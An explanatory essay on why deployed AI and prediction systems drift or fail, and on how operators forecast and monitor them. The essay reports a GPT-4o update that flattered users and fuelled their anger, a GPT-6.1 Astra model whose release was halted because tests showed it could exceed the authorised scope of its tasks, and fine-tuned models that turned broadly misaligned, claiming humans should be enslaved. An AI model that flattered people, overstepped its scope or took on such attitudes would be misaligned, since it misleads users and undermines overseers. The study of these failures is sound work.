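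In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on about 227,000 hospital encounters in four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
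| Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, so the new one is clearly better, but most alerts are still false. The last row counts patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the scores without one, so at Michigan the model was no help with almost a third of the cases.

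The second row partly supports Epic's 2021 reply, because a score of 37 at Emory corresponds to a score of 14 at Michigan. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

The comparison may also overstate the new version's accuracy. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them. Only the new version's alerts reached the doctors. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched, which suggests that the effect was small.

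Hospitals could have foreseen the first version's problems by running it on their own patients before showing the scores to doctors. Many install such tools without doing their own tests. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### Two versions of GPT-4

Epic gave its new model a new version number, but a company that runs a language model on its own servers can replace the model without changing the model's name. OpenAI, however, kept dated versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023 available to programmers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked both versions the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023).

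| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a short interval | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that require several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Programs that run exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs without surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

Variation between runs is too small to explain these differences. On a survey of opinions, for example, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. Repeating the survey with a single version changed 2.8% of answers in one case and 7.0% in the other. An average score could also hide much of the change. GPT-4's medical score fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

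Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the results showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many people had inferred. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime. As TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) explains, the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". On a test containing only primes, that change looks like a collapse in mathematical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor found no such decline when they tried 500 composite numbers.

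Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and the table gives the results on the mixed set. The March model scored 84%, well above the 50% that a model would score by always answering "prime", but a rule that looks only at the last digit would also score about 84%. Primes of this size never end in 5 or an even digit, whereas about two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 do, so the rule would get all the primes and two thirds of the composites right. The score alone therefore does not show whether the March model was doing more than applying such a rule. It may have done better than the rule on the harder numbers and worse on the easy ones, and its reasoning was mostly sound in the eight cases that the researchers read through.

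The counting task, which asked how many happy numbers an interval contained, is better evidence. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1. The June model usually answered that there was one, and giving the same answer every time could not have produced the March model's score of 83.6%. The March model wrote out its steps, in answers averaging over 2,100 characters, while the June model's answers averaged ten. When the researchers did not ask for steps, the two models scored 27.0% and 32.0%. Almost all of the decline therefore came from the June model's failure to write out its steps when told to, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction.

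The June model wrote better programs but put quotation marks and other text around them, so software built around the March model would have failed nine times in ten if it ran the output directly. A company using such software could have removed the extra text with a few lines of code once it knew about the problem. Zou himself says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

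A customer could have foreseen that an update might change some of the model's behaviours, though not which ones, and could have kept using a dated version while testing the next. Customers lack that protection when they use a model name that the supplier can redirect to a new model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

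### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI can be surprised by what its own updates do. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and expected the change to be fairly subtle. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

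OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

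The usual tests before release looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The company decided to trust the positive results.

The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it evaluated the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of approval. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in the trial. OpenAI could have foreseen this, and it has since added tests for sycophancy. It is less clear that OpenAI should have stopped the release because testers were uneasy. People who test many models probably often feel that something is off, and the cases where no problem follows are not reported.

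### Faults in the software around Claude

Users can also get worse answers from a model that nobody has retrained. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software that runs the models.

One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August, when it affected 0.8% of requests. After engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread requests across servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message misdirected. Some users were affected much more than others, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there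 again.

Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected the step that picks the next word. To save time, a program used an approximate method to find the most probable words, and for certain batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. As with the rounding differences between runs, the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until engineers, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, removed the workaround.

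A test of average accuracy would have had little chance of detecting the misdirected requests early on. Suppose that a misdirected request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, a figure invented for illustration. With 0.8% of requests affected, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test would need about 720,000 cases to reduce its margin of error to that size. Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage, and that privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

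Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but similar complaints returned in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that customers were cancelling their subscriptions and that a senior executive at the chip maker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes to the product rather than to the model.

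| Change | In force | What testing had found |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much less waiting |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing wrong |
| An instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | No loss in quality |

The deletion was supposed to happen once, when a user came back to an idle session. A programming error repeated it at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The error got past human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Broader testing of the instruction to write briefly later showed a 3% drop on one test.

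Anthropic foresaw the effect of the reduced reasoning and accepted it, but misjudged how much users would mind. It also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet many users got answers produced with less reasoning, as Anthropic had intended, so the statement is consistent with the rest of the account only if "model" excludes the settings, a distinction that paying users have little reason to care about.

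In both episodes, users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic writes that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary grumbling. In both accounts, as in OpenAI's, a company is explaining its own mistakes. Outsiders could not have obtained the technical details in these accounts, so they cannot check whether the accounts are complete.

### Why cases do not give a failure rate

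People write about failures more often than about systems that work as expected. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 deployed systems fail, and that people publish accounts of 30% of the failures but only 1% of the successes. Readers will find 30 accounts of failure and 9 of success, and might conclude that about three quarters of deployed systems fail, when only one in ten does.

Researchers can also look for failures on purpose. Chen and colleagues write that they wanted to show that substantial drift exists, not to assess ChatGPT as a whole. They mention ChatLog, a much less well-known project that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts of under 5%. In a reply to critics of their flu paper (2014), Lazer and colleagues pointed out that not all big data projects have the problems of Google Flu Trends.

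Some failures never become known, which biases the record the other way. The errors of Google Flu Trends came to light because the CDC kept publishing an independent count, but most systems have no independent data to check them against. A hospital that never compares its alerts with its patients' diagnoses won't discover that most sepsis cases go unflagged. Companies also stop some models before anyone outside can use them. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release because internal tests showed that it could exceed the authorised scope of its tasks.

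Nobody knows the size of either bias, so even a long list of cases would not show how often deployed systems change or fail, but a single case can refute a general claim. The sepsis model case shows that use in hundreds of hospitals is not evidence of accuracy, and the faults at Anthropic show that customers can get worse answers even when the model's coefficients have not changed.

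## Forecasts of what a model will do

In several of the cases just described, someone could have foreseen part of the trouble, but few of the people involved had written down a forecast. Developers of language models do regularly forecast one quantity, a model's loss at the end of training. The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat, so developers try to predict a large run's results from small ones.

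### Forecasting the loss of a larger model

A language model's loss is high when it gave little probability to the words that actually came next. The loss falls in a fairly regular way as networks and their training data grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common formula for this, known as a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of coefficients in the network and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of small runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the network and the data became, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text.

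Training computation, C, is proportional to N × D. The loss above the floor is proportional to C to the power −αβ / (α + β) if a developer divides extra computation between N and D in the best way. If α and β are both 0.3, that power is −0.15, so 100 times the computation roughly halves the loss above the floor. If a small run ends with a loss of 4 and the floor is 2, a run with 100 times the computation should end at about 3, and one with 10,000 times the computation at about 2.5.

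OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a forecast of the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. OpenAI made the forecast from training runs that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the actual loss was close to the prediction. OpenAI published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders cannot verify that the forecast came first.

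The floor is the hardest part to estimate. In the example, the two smallest runs would fit a floor of 1 just as well as a floor of 2, but the forecasts for larger runs differ:

| Computation, relative to the smallest run | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the floor is 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Loss if the floor is 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.89 |

A third small run, with ten times the computation of the smallest, would end at 3.41 in one case and 3.45 in the other, so a little noise could hide the difference. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found the same problem in practice. A law they fitted to networks of 4 to 34 million coefficients gave good forecasts for a network of 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest network in the fit. When they refitted the law to separate samples of runs, the resulting laws agreed near the data but implied very different floors,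 and so very different losses at large sizes.

Forecasts also depend on how well the settings for the small runs are chosen. These settings include the size of each correction to the coefficients, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations for each size of network. When they kept the best of only 4 or 16 combinations, they could not find a usable law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger networks were less sensitive to the settings. At 4 million coefficients, 7.9% of the combinations came within a small margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

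A scaling law describes well-tuned networks, and a badly tuned run can end with a much higher loss than the law predicts. The forecast works partly because the developer controls the training process. Without careful tuning, a scaling law can mislead a whole field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computation should mainly build larger networks, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the data should grow at the same rate as the network. Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that, by the later law, early language models had trained on too little data. They cite work that traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count coefficients and how carefully to tune small networks.

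### From the loss to a test score

Users care less about the loss than about whether a model can answer their questions. Researchers might be able to forecast a test score from the loss, much as they can estimate accuracy on a new test set from a line fitted to other models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works, using other researchers' published results for 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

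Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard. On some of the others, models with a lower loss scored worse, or scores moved in one direction and then reversed. Other tasks had very noisy scores, no trend at all, or scores that stayed flat before jumping.

The 39% figure applies to this collection of tasks and models, and a different experiment could produce another figure. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On a set of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean law in one study but went up and down in the other, which used fewer answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models' losses were too similar, while the other found a trend across a wider range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might likewise look regular with more varied models.

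The choice of text used to measure the loss can also change the conclusion. Researchers need a common text to compare models trained on different collections. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two training collections on questions about short passages, and found that one looked better when they measured the loss on web pages and the other when they used code. They add that their results apply to current practice, and that better methods may one day make such forecasts reliable.

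A developer who only wants to choose between two network designs may not need to forecast scores. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on other researchers' finding that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities once they reach the same loss, whatever their design. The developer can then pick the design that reaches a given loss with less compute, even if she can't say what the finished model will be able to do. This doesn't work if she also changes the training data.

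### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Scores that stay flat and then jump as models grow have caused the most argument. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They conclude that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage" produced by how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get every step right to succeed, and errors in different steps are independent. A model with accuracy p on each step then completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

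| Accuracy on each step | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 11% | 20% | 35% | 60% |

Per-step accuracy rises by five points each time, but success on the whole task rises by 9, then 15, then 25 points. A forecaster with only the first two whole-task scores who extended them in a straight line would expect 38% in the last column. If she extended the per-step accuracies instead and calculated whole-task success from the result, she would get the correct 60%.

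Her forecast would still be sensitive to small errors in the accuracy per step, because they grow over ten steps. If she expected 93% instead of 95%, she would forecast 48% for the whole task instead of 60%. The jump is also real for a customer who needs all ten steps done correctly, since a report with one wrong step may be useless. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is best read as advice to forecasters about what to measure.

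Scoring does not explain every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. This counterexample doesn't establish how many of the jumps on ordinary tests have such a cause. It does qualify the conclusion of Wei and colleagues, because although the scores of networks with too few layers can't be used to predict when success will come, anyone who has worked out the minimum number of layers can forecast the jump exactly.

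The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that finer scoring smooths some jumps in performance but not others. In some experiments, networks that differ only in their random seed fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many networks can then rise gradually with size, even though each network either has the ability or lacks it. A developer who can afford only one large training run therefore cannot tell from a smooth forecast of the average whether her network will have the ability.

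### Easy questions and hard ones

Users often judge whether to trust an answer by how hard the question looks. This is sensible with people, because somebody who can multiply large numbers can almost certainly add small ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined whether it also works for language models. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and tasks such as rearranging a list. They rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people they expected to get it wrong, and used 15 different wordings for each kind of task.

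The models gave fewer correct answers as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty helps to predict a model's errors. But the models were generally unreliable even on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions of any kind, after allowing for guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy science questions, but otherwise it improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

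Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give the example of a model that can add numbers of 50 digits but fails at "Add 3913 and 92". It may answer correctly if the user types "3913 + 92 =" instead. The earliest models usually failed at addition, so users could predict the failure and nobody relied on them for sums. People are tempted to use a better model as a calculator, and they cannot easily foresee its remaining errors.

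Earlier models also often avoided a question, for example by replying with something that was not an answer. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. The models are from 2020 to 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the result still refutes the general assumption that a model must become reliable on everything easy before it becomes more capable.

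### Rating what a question demands

A question can be hard in several ways, and a single number for how difficult people find it doesn't show which ones apply. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes each question by 18 numbers. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it requires keeping track of what she believes, so the puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

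The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o rates each of 16,108 test questions on the 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. It follows written instructions with examples for every level.
2. The model under study answers all the questions.
3. A random forest learns which combinations of ratings go with right and wrong answers. It also receives a nineteenth number, for how hard the answer is to guess.
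4. For a new question, GPT-4o supplies the ratings and the random forest gives a probability that the model will answer correctly.

Researchers can also summarise a model by its ability on each scale, defined as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. In the version of their study published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a small reasoning model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical question from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model gets 90.5% of the collection right. It gets 13.3% right on a set of olympiad problems with demands of 4 or 5 on some scales.

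The preprint compares the method with two others for 15 language models. One is a language model trained to predict success from the question's text. The other uses the same kind of random forest but replaces the ratings with numbers that represent the question's words. The table gives each method's AUC for ranking questions a model gets right above those it gets wrong. Each AUC is an average over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

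| Questions to be forecast | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast would give an AUC of 0.5 in every row, because every question would get the same probability. The ratings therefore help predict results on individual questions, and they keep more of their predictive value on unfamiliar questions than the other methods do. The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. Unlike a model's own stated confidence, these probabilities come from outside the model and are available before it answers.

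With an AUC of 0.75, the method still ranks the wrong answer above the right one in a quarter of pairs. The drop in AUC from familiar tasks to new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their collection, which has few extremely hard questions and leaves many combinations of demands uncovered. They expect better coverage to make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones. They may be right, but the new benchmarks would then resemble the training questions in their demands, so they would be less new. A question can also be hard in a way that none of the 18 scales covers. *Scales++* (2025) has since reused the scales to choose small test sets, which could make it easier to collect results for more models.

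### Task horizons

Progress over time can look much more orderly than performance on individual tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

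On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, a curve of the kind METR uses has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

The two horizons fix k at about 0.58. With that value, the curve predicts a 71% success rate on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds. The last figure should not be taken literally, because it lies far outside the range where the data can test the curve. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few faulty tasks could change the result.

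An agent with a 50% chance of success may fail the same tasks every time, fail different tasks on different runs, or do some of both. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's tests. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and succeeded in some runs on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks the agent can do, and an operator could reduce it by trying a task a few times. METR usually ran each task only six times, so some tasks will look more consistent than they are.

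The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. Even if the trend is accepted as exponential, a forecast depends on which years are used to fit it. On the new set, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. If it continued for a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by about 3.6 and the second by about 17.

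METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best agents had become too capable for the test to show whether the trend continued.

A related forecast has already proved too low. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task, in human working time, models can complete without first writing out their reasoning. It put GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The forecasters' median was that they would pass seven minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, and even the low end is about twice the level forecast for 2028. The estimate is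 rough because the set contains too few long problems and the calculation assumes that the model would fail every problem that takes people two hours or more.

### Narrow training with broad effects

All these forecasts concern how well a model will do on something already chosen for measurement. A change in training can also affect behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to one job. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, analyse a case from their earlier work in which a language model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Such models could claim, for example, that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this effect emergent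 misalignment.

An engineer who planned this training would probably have expected insecure code and tested for it. Scores on ordinary programs would not have given her a reason to ask about the model's attitude to humanity. A model that has learned to write bad code and one that has learned to be harmful more generally can give the same answers to programming questions. She would have been in the same position as the observer described by Bellot and colleagues, whose data fit two different causal models.

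The effect appears in more than one model and more than one kind of data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers repeated the insecure-code training with GPT-4.1 and had the resulting model generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Someone reading these numbers beforehand would have had no obvious reason to expect this.

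Betley and colleagues call the phenomenon unexpected, but people's surprise after a result is weak evidence about what they could have predicted. A proper test would ask experts, before the experiment, to assign a probability to each outcome on a list of possibilities. Even then, the list would give them a hint, because it would include an outcome they might never have thought of.

Once researchers knew about the effect, they could begin to predict its details. A fine-tuned model misbehaves more on some questions than on others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations recorded before the narrow training could predict how well aligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards. Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally while it reads a question. The paper also reports that the training shifted activations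 in similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated test questions, which may help explain why its effects spread. A developer might use such a method to guess which questions will bring out the worst answers, but she would first need a reason to suspect that training a model on code could affect the answers to those questions.

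## Monitoring and correction: control without full prediction

An operator who cannot predict a system's failures may still be able to notice them and limit the damage, as a thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. The operator needs a measurement that shows when performance has fallen and a correction that works. The measurement is often the harder part because outcomes can take time to appear. A music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave finds out weeks later who left, and a bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults.

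### Watching the inputs

Inputs are available immediately, so operators commonly monitor them. A drift detector compares recent inputs with an older reference set and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. For a numerical input such as income, many detectors use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of last year's loan applicants earned under £30,000 and 45% of this year's do, the gap at that income is 0.15, so the statistic is at least 0.15. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for health data that uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

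Whether the alarm sounds depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the change. With n cases in each set, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 √(2/n). This threshold is 0.136 for 200 cases and about 0.002 for a million. A busy service will therefore get alarms about trivial changes, and a small clinic may miss large ones.

Even a large shift in the inputs may not lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 95% of clear cases and 70% of borderline ones, and 40% of cases are borderline, so its accuracy is 85%. If the borderline share falls by 20 points, accuracy rises to 90%, but if it grows by the same amount, accuracy falls to 80%. If the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, as in the overnight swap of "cat" and "dog", the detector gives no alarm. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*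 (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that drift in the inputs correlates only weakly with lost performance, although engineers rely on it as a substitute for measuring performance.

The second part of the dashi library trains models on data from one batch, such as a single month or hospital, and tests them on the other batches. This measures lost accuracy directly, but it needs the correct answer for each case. It also tests the library's own models, and the model a hospital uses might react differently to the same shift.

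### A changed population or a broken pipeline

An alarm also does not show what has changed. Suppose the streaming service's records show a sharp drop in listening. Subscribers may really be listening less, and if so, more of them will leave. Or the program that combines two data tables may have failed to match some subscribers to their listening records and entered zeros. Those subscribers are as likely to stay as before, but the model now receives false information about them. The recorded listening figures can look the same in both cases, although the first may require retraining the model and the second may require repairing the program.

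Leest and colleagues show that existing methods for estimating current performance implicitly assume one cause or the other. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, so it gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport, as they apply it, assumes that only the recording has changed, so it pairs new cases with old ones and carries over the old labels. They tested both methods on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave, and compared the estimated F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) with the true one.

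| What changed | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching of tables | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both had changed, simply assuming that performance was the same as before gave an error of 0.06, better than either method.

Their own method reproduces both the population change and the fault on old data with known answers. For example, if ages are now missing for 60% of subscribers, it deletes ages from the old records at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then weights the old records to match today's population, using only features the fault has not affected, and measures the model's accuracy on the result. In tests on the streaming data with missing fields, this estimate was wrong by about 3 points on average. Reproducing only the population change gave an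 error of 4.5 points, and only the fault, 12.3. The combined method was usually the most accurate on the other data sets too, though simpler methods beat it on some measures.

These results are for faults that the researchers introduced themselves and specified for the method. In a real incident, finding the fault may be most of the work. With four simultaneous faults, the estimates improved steadily as the researchers specified more of them, so partial knowledge helps.

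A twelve-week example shows how the method could help an operator decide which faults to repair. The researchers introduced five faults, and the true answers arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the largest fault was a failure to match user profiles for many subscribers, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. A fault in the payment data mattered most. By week 12, one set of listening data was badly out of date, yet refreshing it would have lowered the F1 score. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish.

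### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simpler estimate that uses only the model's confidence. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 old cases correctly. An engineer picks the confidence threshold that 900 of the old cases exceed, say 0.72. If 810 of 1,000 new cases exceed it, she estimates an accuracy of 81% on the new cases. The 900 most confident old cases need not be the 900 correct ones, because only the totals have to match.

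On newly collected versions of ImageNet, the better of two variants of the estimate was wrong by 0.8 points on average, while an estimate from the disagreement between two networks was wrong by 6.2. The same variant was much less accurate where an operator most needs it, on pictures of unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. On four such collections, it was wrong by between 6.6 and 18.3 points.

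Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. Even someone with complete knowledge of the old distribution and the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if their assumptions about the shift determine P(y|x) for that data. Suppose a clinic diagnoses an illness whenever a patient coughs. Of 1,000 earlier patients, 500 were ill and 400 of those coughed, while 50 of the 500 healthy patients coughed, so the rule was right for 850. Of 1,000 new patients, only 170 cough.

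- The illness may have become rarer, with its symptoms unchanged (label shift). Then 100 patients are ill, of whom 80 cough, and 810 of the 900 healthy ones do not. The rule is right for 890.
- The chance of illness given a cough, or no cough, may be unchanged (covariate shift). Then about 151 of the 170 who cough are ill, and about 679 of the other 830 are healthy. The rule is right for 830.

The coughs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the coughs must be wrong in at least one case. If the illness now causes different symptoms, the accuracy could be almost anything.

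Such estimates can still be useful despite the theorem, because an operator often knows something about the shift. But the theorem is a reason to pay for some labels as well. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 randomly chosen new cases with known answers give a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

### Steering the rate of misses

If the right answers arrive promptly, an operator can correct a system continuously without knowing how the data are changing. Suppose a shop forecasts each day's sales as a range and wants the range to contain the true figure on 90% of days. Conformal inference sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of earlier forecasts were within 40 items of the true figure, the range is the new forecast plus or minus 40. The usual guarantee of 90% coverage requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't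 affect their probability, and drift breaks this condition.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the method adjust itself. On day t, the range is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − αₜ of past errors, where αₜ is a working level. Once the true figure is known, the level changes by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which widens the next range. A hit raises the level by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which narrows the next range slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stays steady only if one range in ten misses.

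The level cannot drift away for ever. Below 0, the method gives an infinitely wide range, which cannot miss, so the level rises again. Above 1, it gives an empty range, which always misses, so the level falls. It therefore stays between −0.05 and 1.05. If it starts at 0.1, it can never be more than 0.95 from its starting point. Every miss above or below the expected tenth moves it by 0.05, so after T days the number of misses differs from T/10 by at most

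0.95 / 0.05 = 19

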